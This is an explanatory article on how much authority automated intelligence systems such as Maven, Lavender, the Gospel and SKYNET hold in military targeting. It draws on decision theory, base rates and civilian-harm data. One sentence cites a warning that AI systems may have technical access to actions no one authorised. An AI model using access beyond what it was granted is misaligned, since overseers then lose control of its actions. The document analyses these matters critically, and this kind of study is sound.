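# Delegating authority and responsibility to automated intelligence systems

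## What does it mean to give authority to an automated intelligence system?

An automated intelligence system is software that collects, sorts or interprets information and gives findings or recommendations to a person making a decision. "Intelligence" here means information gathered and analyzed for a decision-maker, as in "intelligence agency". Armies use such systems to find vehicles in satellite images, translate intercepted calls and propose targets. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by Palantir, combines several of these jobs. Most such software is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Much of the dispute about it is over how much that person really decides in practice.

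### From a question to a report

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, plainly defines intelligence work as "trying to find out stuff about the world" to decide what to do next. Agencies usually draw the process as a cycle. CIA's *The intelligence cycle* has five steps: direction, collection, processing, analysis and delivery. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works* adds a sixth, evaluation, which continues throughout the cycle. In practice, agencies move back and forth between the steps, but the steps help show where software is used.

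Direction means deciding what to ask. Policymakers and commanders still do this, though they can delegate a standing question to a machine by setting a rule, such as an alert whenever a ship enters a given strait. Collection means gathering information by satellite, radar, intercept, informant or web search. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software, cites the firm Clearview AI, which says it has compiled 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media.

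Processing turns raw material into something an analyst can use. The CIA gives the example of an analyst counting the aircraft at a foreign base in a satellite photograph, which an object-detection model can now do. The company Primer markets a similar tool for audio, which it says filters out music and interference, picks out Russian speech, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points.

In analysis, systems interpret the material. Some merge many feeds into one picture of an area, and others score people or places. According to Wood and colleagues, the Israeli military's Lavender system combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person in its database. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The last step is delivering the result to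 whoever asked for it. Language models draft briefings and answer typed questions, and some systems also recommend an action.

The main reason to automate intelligence work is the volume of data. Dstl estimates that reading everything now available would take millions of analysts. In the same guide, it distinguishes puzzles, such as where the tanks are, from mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. More data can solve a puzzle, and someone can check the answer, but a mystery has no answer yet. Dstl also says its researchers struggled to measure whether the software had helped the analysts, partly because nobody knows what would have happened if the commander had acted differently.

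### One image, four kinds of statement

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled depot, and a detection model labels fourteen shapes in the northern yard as missile launchers. "Fourteen launchers stand in the northern yard" is a finding, a statement about what is there. It may be false, because the shapes may be fuel trucks or decoys. But whether it is true depends only on what is in the yard, and a closer look would settle it.

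An analyst, or a second model, now adds that the launchers will probably leave within two days, and puts the chance at 70 per cent. This is an estimate because it goes beyond the image and relies on an assumption, perhaps that launchers seen beside fuel trucks have usually moved soon afterwards. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95, and separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. A commander would want to know that basis, because an estimate of 70 per cent can rest on ten years of observation or on one blurred image.

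"Strike the yard before dawn" and "send a drone for a second look" are both recommendations, and the photograph alone gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, somebody has to judge how bad it would be to hit fourteen fuel trucks and their drivers, and how bad it would be to let fourteen launchers get away. Every recommendation therefore depends on a view about what matters, even if nobody wrote it down. ODNI bars analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy viewpoint, which is one way to keep such views out of the estimate.

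The decision occurs when the commander orders the drone to launch. That order has an effect in the world, and others can ask the commander to account for it.

On a screen, all of this may appear only as a red box with a label, a percentage and a button. An error in the label is the same whether the software only reports the finding or also nominates the yard as a target, but Wood and colleagues point out that the two cases differ in how much depends on the output.

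### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Decision authority is the power to settle what is done. It is formal when a rule grants it, and actual when others follow the output in practice. Delegation only means letting a system perform a step that a person would otherwise perform, and relying on the result. Responsibility means being the proper person or body to answer for an outcome, whether morally, legally or within an organisation. A person can hand over one of these without the others. For example, a commander who lets software count launchers has delegated the counting, but has given up no formal authority and will probably still have to answer for the strike.

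Organisations also grant authority for particular actions. For example, an organisation may allow a system to reorder a queue but forbid it to close a case. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes this point about research teams, and it applies readily to other settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against relying on a policy document to determine what a system can do, since the system may have technical access to actions that no one has authorised.

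The distinction between formal and actual authority predates automated intelligence systems. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of it, using "real" for what is here called "actual". A superior has the right to choose among projects, some of them harmful, and a subordinate investigates and proposes one. Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns enough to choose for herself, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The superior picks the project she prefers if she is informed and otherwise accepts the proposal, because choosing blindly could well be worse. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a commander is so busy that *E* is 0.1, and *e* is 0.9 for her source of proposals, this probability is 0.81. She keeps her formal right to decide, but the source determines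 the choice in about four cases in five.

The superior in this model rubber-stamps proposals because that is her best move, not because anyone is lazy or careless. Overload and urgency both make rubber-stamping more common. But it is her best move only if the average proposal does her more good than harm, as Aghion and Tirole assume. That assumption is doubtful for a proposed air strike, because one wrong strike may do far more harm than one right strike does good. An uninformed commander might then do better to refuse.

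The comparison with a subordinate is also imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as a career, and software has none. The people who build and configure the software do have aims, however. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far language models would change their advice when the circumstances of a business decision changed. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that fits a model to its maker's chosen values. The later version was much less able to switch its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. An organisation that buys such a model can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo that training. Park calls this arrangement "stacked delegation", in which the organisation relies on a system whose possible recommendations the vendor has already limited. The scenarios concerned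 managers, not commanders, so the size of the effect in military software is an open question.

A system with no formal authority gains actual authority mostly through how it arranges what people see on the screen. If an analyst arrives to 400 overnight alerts and has time for 40, the software's ranking determines which 360 go unopened, though all of them remain available. Selection has its effect earlier. If the detector was never set to look for ambulances, no ambulance appears beside the launchers, and the officer approving the strike has no reason to ask about one. Defaults also affect decisions, so if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, approvals will rise even if nobody changes their mind about the evidence. Park points to a long line of research in which framing and defaults steer choices regardless of substance. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano,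 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that ranking, framing and narrowing already constrain commanders' independent judgment in this way. It offers no measurements, but the mechanism requires little more than a shortage of time.

A subordinate can hold actual authority without anything having gone wrong. Every chief of staff decides what reaches the general's desk, and Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in giving subordinates real influence because they then work harder to find things out. Deference may also be earned. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes users granting a system informal authority because it has been consistently competent, but notes that merely perceived competence has the same effect. What matters is whether the person with the formal right could still use it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, approval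 is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise approval may become a formality, especially given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Stages and levels

If authority can sit at several points in the process, asking whether a system "is autonomous" will not locate it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer description. They divided any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the degrees they used a ten-point scale, which fits the deciding stage most naturally:

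1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and then informs the person.
8. It informs the person afterwards only if asked.
9. It informs the person afterwards only if its own program calls for it.
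10. It decides and acts with no reference to the person.

Primer's audio tool and Lavender make a useful contrast. The placements below are judgments based on public descriptions, and someone with access to either system might place it one step higher or lower.

| Stage | Primer's audio tool | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: scans and filters intercepted audio | High: draws on phone, messaging and social media data |
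| Analysing it | Fairly high: translates and summarises | High: gives each person a risk score |
| Deciding | Level 1: proposes no action | Level 3 or 4: ranks people and flags the top scores for possible attack |
| Acting | Level 1 | Level 1: people order and carry out any strike |

The bottom row is the same for both systems. A rule based only on who carries out the strike would treat them alike, even though one proposes whom to kill and the other summarises radio traffic.

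In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the levels in such a scheme predict how people will perform with a real system or help anyone design a highly automated one. Their doubts are a good reason not to treat "level 4" as a safety rating, but the scheme is still a better way than a single word to describe which step a machine performs.

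### In, on and out of the loop

Military debate mostly uses three coarser categories. With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. On the ten-level scale, "in" extends up to level 5, "on" begins at level 6, and "out" covers the top. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's definitions depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication, so a crude weapon can operate with less human involvement than a very advanced analysis model.

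The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, because someone with only two seconds to veto an action can hardly veto it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning fully autonomous weapons, classed some on-the-loop weapons as out of the loop in effect because human supervision of them was so limited.

The meaning of "in the loop" is also unclear. Human Rights Watch applied the term to robots that can select targets but use force only on a human command. The Pentagon directive that the Congressional Research Service summarises applies it to weapons that engage only targets "selected by a human operator". If software nominates a depot and an officer presses "approve", the officer has formally selected the target. Whether the officer has selected it in practice depends on everything that happened before the approval, which the loop terms do not describe.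 The directive would not settle the matter, because it covers only weapons, and software that merely nominates targets is not a weapon.

The term "AI" is even less informative. Wood and colleagues argue for dropping it from these debates as far as possible, since an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition raises the problems of false matches and bias between ethnic groups. A speech tool hardly raises these problems but may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A platform that merges dozens of feeds and issues alerts can inherit the faults of every model inside it and add some from its interface. Saying that AI should or should not have authority in war leaves open which of these systems is meant and which step it would perform.

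Once the system and the step are clear, three questions remain. How much authority do automated intelligence systems hold, and how much should they hold? Who should be held responsible when people act on a system's error? Why has deciding whether to trust a report and act on it been so much harder to automate than the counting, translating and ranking that come before?

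## How much authority do these systems hold today?

Officially, these systems hold very little authority. The Pentagon, the Israeli military and the CIA all say that people make the decisions that matter, but they publish almost nothing about how often those people reject the software's output. Outsiders therefore have to infer how much authority a system actually has from how it works, how fast people work with it and what insiders have told journalists.

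### Maven, from drone video to strike orders

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get through a backlog of drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had recorded more footage than its analysts could watch, and some was never viewed. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two things that people call Maven. One is a set of computer-vision models that find and label objects in video and satellite images. The other is the Maven Smart System, the platform that shows those labels on a map alongside radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces.

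Maven has grown quickly. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September.

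CSIS bases its account of the steps in a strike mostly on the Pentagon's and Palantir's own demonstrations, so the table shows how the system is meant to work.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in live video | Checks the label |
| Selection | Shows the detection on a map with other intelligence | Chooses which detections to pursue |
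| Matching | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assessment | Shows video of the site afterwards | Judges the result |

A person has formal authority at every step. The software probably has the most influence at the first step, because a person watching hours of video is less likely to notice an object if the software hasn't drawn a box around it.

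*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how one software detection led to an attack in Syria in 2019. During the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Inside were three men who, according to the survivor, Barakat, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people apparently judged it to be a threat, but they would not have been judging that vehicle without the software.

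Palantir can now shorten the later steps as well. The defence publisher Janes spoke to the company in May 2026, and Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform can connect the sensor to the weapon once a person approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval from a phone or tablet. This arrangement is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

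### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven concerns targeting cells, the teams that find targets and match weapons to them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

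That comparison is between an exercise and a war, and other technology also advanced in the roughly two decades between them, so it cannot isolate what AI contributed. Putting the data in one place may explain much of the reduction in staff. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If that were literally true of the Iraq cell, merging the data would have cut its staff from 2,000 to 60 without any AI labelling. The claim has also been repeated without its context. In an interview quoted in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir's chief architect for Maven presented the drop from 2,000 to 20 as a change in normal staffing and did not mention an exercise.

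Even if the ratio is only roughly right, twenty people with the workload of 2,000 cannot redo the software's work, so they have to take most of it on trust. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it cites measurements only of speed and staffing. The exercise described in Breaking Defense (2025) also measured only speed, with one cell cutting the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.

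### Maven in the war with Iran

US forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which matches a White House count in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece citing Reuters, puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

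A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer, since many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which fits the 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) gives for the later weeks.

"Supported" is also vague. It could mean that Maven's models found the target, or only that an officer used the platform to check which aircraft had enough fuel. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Stanley said a human always analyses the situation and applies "context, and legal intent". The first day's strikes nonetheless hit a girls' school in Minab, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played.

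The platform now includes language models too. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents, build their own assistants and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst types a question about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. During the Iran war, the underlying model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove in a dispute over contract terms. The opinion piece, citing The Washington Post, says Maven and Claude suggested coordinates and ranked targets. If so, they produced recommendations as well as summaries.

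The volume of text also limits how much of it people can have checked. Breaking Defense reports a peak of about 20 billion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. Averaged over CSIS's estimated 80,000 users, that is 250,000 tokens each, or very roughly 190,000 words, which would take more than twelve hours to read at an ordinary speed. Much of it was probably automated processing of documents and feeds that no person read in full.

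### How accurate is the detection?

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited at second hand in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first models scored below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10. In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The models did worse outside the deserts that dominated their training data. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026.

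Newer claims are more favourable but harder to check. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite imagery, runs its own branch of Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving models to "meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking among the programme's achievements, but it gives no scores and does not describe the tests. Defense One (2025) reports that the time between an object appearing and being detected had fallen by 80 per cent, which is again a measure of speed.

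The scores are worth having because a high score on easy images would be weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones. A speaker on The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, compared finding intelligence targets in satellite images with recognising faces at passport control. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the passport camera's picture, whereas a target may fill a minute fraction of a satellite image, and its owner is usually trying to hide it.

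People also still do more of this work than the Iran figures suggest. SCSP, a think tank that wants faster adoption, complains in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to examine imagery. SCSP has an interest in overstating that reliance, but its complaint is some evidence against the idea that software has already taken over the task.

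### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi looked at Somalia to examine whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. Manson reports that Maven arrived there in December 2017. The analysis, which Airwars published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, and the third follows from the first two.

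| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came with the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The difference between the two shares in the last row could easily be chance, because they correspond to only about 9 strikes before and a little over 30 after.

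The counts depend on how Airwars compiles them. It gathers local reports of each alleged strike and grades their quality. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with at least "fair" reporting or US confirmation. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, so the comparison probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has revised its records since. Much of the information from before 2019 came originally from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The main record-keeper may therefore have changed halfway through the "after" period, and a more thorough one would find more deaths even if the actual number had stayed the same.

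US rules changed at about the same time, which is the larger difficulty. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors.

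The "before" period included about fifteen months under the strict rule and nine under the looser one, while the entire "after" period fell under the looser rule. The second period would therefore probably have had more strikes and deaths even without Maven.

So the analysis cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. It also cannot rule Maven out as a cause, because a tool for finding more targets faster could well lead to more strikes. Its more defensible conclusion is that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm. This is relevant to Palantir's claim, made to Airwars and The Intercept, that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians". To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon has not released that information for most strikes.

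### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza that propose targets. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to an enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender scores individual people.

Before it used the Gospel, Israel's air force sometimes ran out of targets in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year. In the war of May 2021, he said, the division using the Gospel produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. According to another account, the Gospel produced about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 50 attacks a day over eleven days would total 550. On either account, a shortage of targets no longer limited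 the bombing. By early November 2023, the military said the division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza.

Kohavi's "half" is one of the few publicly available numbers on what people do with such recommendations. It is unclear from this number whether analysts rejected the other half as wrong or the air force had no time to act on them.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reviewed the 2021 war and found that the Gospel's training data contained examples of targets but none of non-targets, because the military had discarded the cases that analysts examined and rejected. A model trained this way has little basis for recognising a harmless building that looks suspicious. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed this.

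The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. They said the system at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding 90 per cent of them accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the men were listed wrongly. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

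The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides are partly describing different things, since a directive can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. In that case the list has most of the actual authority, even though the officer formally holds it. But the two sides do contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant, and outsiders cannot settle that without access to the system. The officers' accounts are also anonymous and may not represent every unit.

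Later reporting by The Washington Post focused on the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If Lavender produces scores, as the officers say, someone has to choose the score above which a man becomes a potential target. Lowering that cut-off adds names to the list, and those are the names with the weakest evidence. This human decision has far more effect than any single approval because it applies to thousands of people at once. One of the officers defended accepting the software's margin of error, saying that in wartime it was not worth spending much manpower and time on a junior militant.

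People also decided what to do with the longer lists. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, and believed that it now attacked suspected operatives' houses regardless of rank. Without the software, though, the military could hardly have found enough junior members for this policy to matter. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may therefore have decided much less than the commanders who set the policy without ever seeing that name.

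### Spy satellites and written intelligence

Some systems hold authority much earlier in the process, over what an agency looks at. One is Sentient, which belongs to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the operator of US spy satellites. Its core development ran from 2010 to 2016. According to declassified documents and officials' public remarks, the software combines data from many sensors, looks for unusual activity, forecasts what may happen next and redirects satellites to watch for it. If one satellite detects something odd at a port, for example, the software can send another to take a closer look, reportedly with little or no human input.

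Most of the rest is classified, including how the software sets its priorities, how often its forecasts come true and when a person can overrule it. How much control it has over the satellites is also uncertain. In 2025 the NRO's director, Christopher Scolese, still described moving away from tasking each satellite by hand as a goal. No public account describes Sentient choosing targets to attack. But if it points a satellite at one place, analysts may get no images of another.

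Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* called the report "fully autonomous". None of the three articles says who chose the question, whether anyone checked the text or who received it, so "without humans" claims more than Ellis's reported remarks support.

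Ellis also said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", though it will help them draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. A busy official may read little else. An analyst given a drafted conclusion can still reject it but will probably find editing it easier, so drafting is harder to separate from thinking than Ellis implies. The agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026), and expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

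A US military analyst's use of a chatbot in 2026 illustrates what can go wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarizes a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. During the war with Iran, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command.

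The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined it more closely. They found that its conclusion had come from a chatbot, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

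This chatbot had no formal authority and, unlike Lavender, no place in an official targeting process. It answered one analyst's question, and the answer gained influence as people passed it on, because each reader took it for the work of the person who had sent it. A human check stopped the operation, but only after the analyst, and then the commanders who first received the report, had missed the error. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI errors in target selection.

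## When is a machine's report good enough to act on?

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship once they learned that a chatbot had supplied the report's conclusion. If the ship had been carrying parts for nuclear weapons, that would have been a serious mistake. Anyone who receives an uncertain report risks either acting on a false report or dismissing a true one, and decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a rule for weighing these risks.

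### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, given everything the commander knows. Let *C* be the loss from acting on the report if it is false, and *B* the loss from failing to act on it if it is true. Both losses are measured relative to the right choice in the same situation, so the right choice has a loss of zero.

If the commander acts, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she holds back, her expected cost is *p* × *B*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is smaller than *p* × *B*, which rearranges to:

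*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Suppose the commander is looking for missile launchers hidden in walled yards, and thinks striking a harmless yard is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one. Then *C* is 20, *B* is 1 and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Equivalently, the rule is to act when the odds that the yard is hostile, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed *C* / *B*, which here is 20 to 1. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

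Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* They asked how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting cases. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But a doctor wants to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

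### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one yard in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of hostile yards and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The commander's threshold of 95 per cent applies to the chance that a flagged yard is hostile, not the chance that a hostile yard is flagged. Among 1,000 yards, the detector would flag about one hostile yard and ten harmless ones, so a flagged yard has only about a 9 per cent chance of being hostile.

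| Out of 100,000 yards | Hostile | Harmless | Chance that a yard in this row is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yards | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one source | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Flagged by two independent sources | about 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| Flagged by three independent sources | about 86 | about 0.1 | 99.9% |

A yard flagged once is still probably harmless, because harmless yards are so common that the 1 per cent flagged by mistake outnumber the detected hostile ones by more than ten to one.

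The base rate, the share of all yards that are hostile, matters as much as the quality of the detector. In an area where one yard in ten is hostile, a yard flagged by the same detector would have a 91 per cent chance of being hostile. A commander therefore cannot judge from a test score alone how far to believe a flag. The base rate can also fall during a campaign. If strikes destroy most of the hostile yards and leave the harmless ones standing, later flags are more likely to be false even though the software has not changed.

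Each independent flag multiplies the odds that a yard is hostile by 95, because a flag is 95 times as likely on a hostile yard as on a harmless one. A second source of equal quality therefore raises the probability from 8.7 to 90 per cent, which is still below the threshold. Striking all 100 or so yards with two flags would destroy about 90 hostile ones and hit about 10 harmless ones. If each wrong strike counts as 20 units of harm and each hostile yard left alone as one, the wrong strikes would do 200 units of harm, whereas leaving all the yards alone would do 90.

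These figures depend heavily on the two sources being independent, meaning that when the first is wrong about a yard, the second is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it too. Two models trained on the same images may well not be independent, and neither may two analysts who rely on the same outdated file. If the second source repeats the first one's output, the probability stays at 8.7 per cent. Even if the second source repeats only one in ten of the first one's false alarms, and is otherwise independent, two flags give a probability of 45 per cent instead of 90.

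### SKYNET and the phones of Pakistan

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, faced a far lower base rate than one in 1,000. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders from how people in Pakistan travelled and used their phones. The analysts started with seven phone-and-SIM pairs belonging to known couriers. They trained a model on six pairs, tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and repeated this, leaving out a different pair each time.

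With the cut-off set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

Even at these low rates, the programme would produce thousands of false alarms, because it scanned about 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a rate of 0.18 per cent would falsely flag about 99,000 phones. At 0.008 per cent, the number would be 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan. If there were 100, the better model would find 50 of them among the 4,400 false alarms, so a flagged phone would have about a 1 per cent chance of belonging to a courier. For the score alone to meet the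 commander's 95 per cent threshold, al-Qaeda's leaders would have needed about 167,000 couriers.

The rates are also uncertain because they rest on few cases. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is about eight phones, and the miss rate comes from seven couriers. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The analysts may have underestimated the model, because they counted every randomly chosen phone as a non-target when a few might have belonged to couriers.

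The analysts had some reason to think the scores were useful. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already under surveillance, which is 46 times what chance would produce. But this evidence is weaker than it looks if the same cause led to both the earlier surveillance and the high scores.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was the highest-scoring match among people who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages for broadcast, so his phone may have moved like a courier's. He was also already on a US watch list. The government has not explained why, but if his reporting trips led to both the listing and the score, neither is independent evidence for the other.

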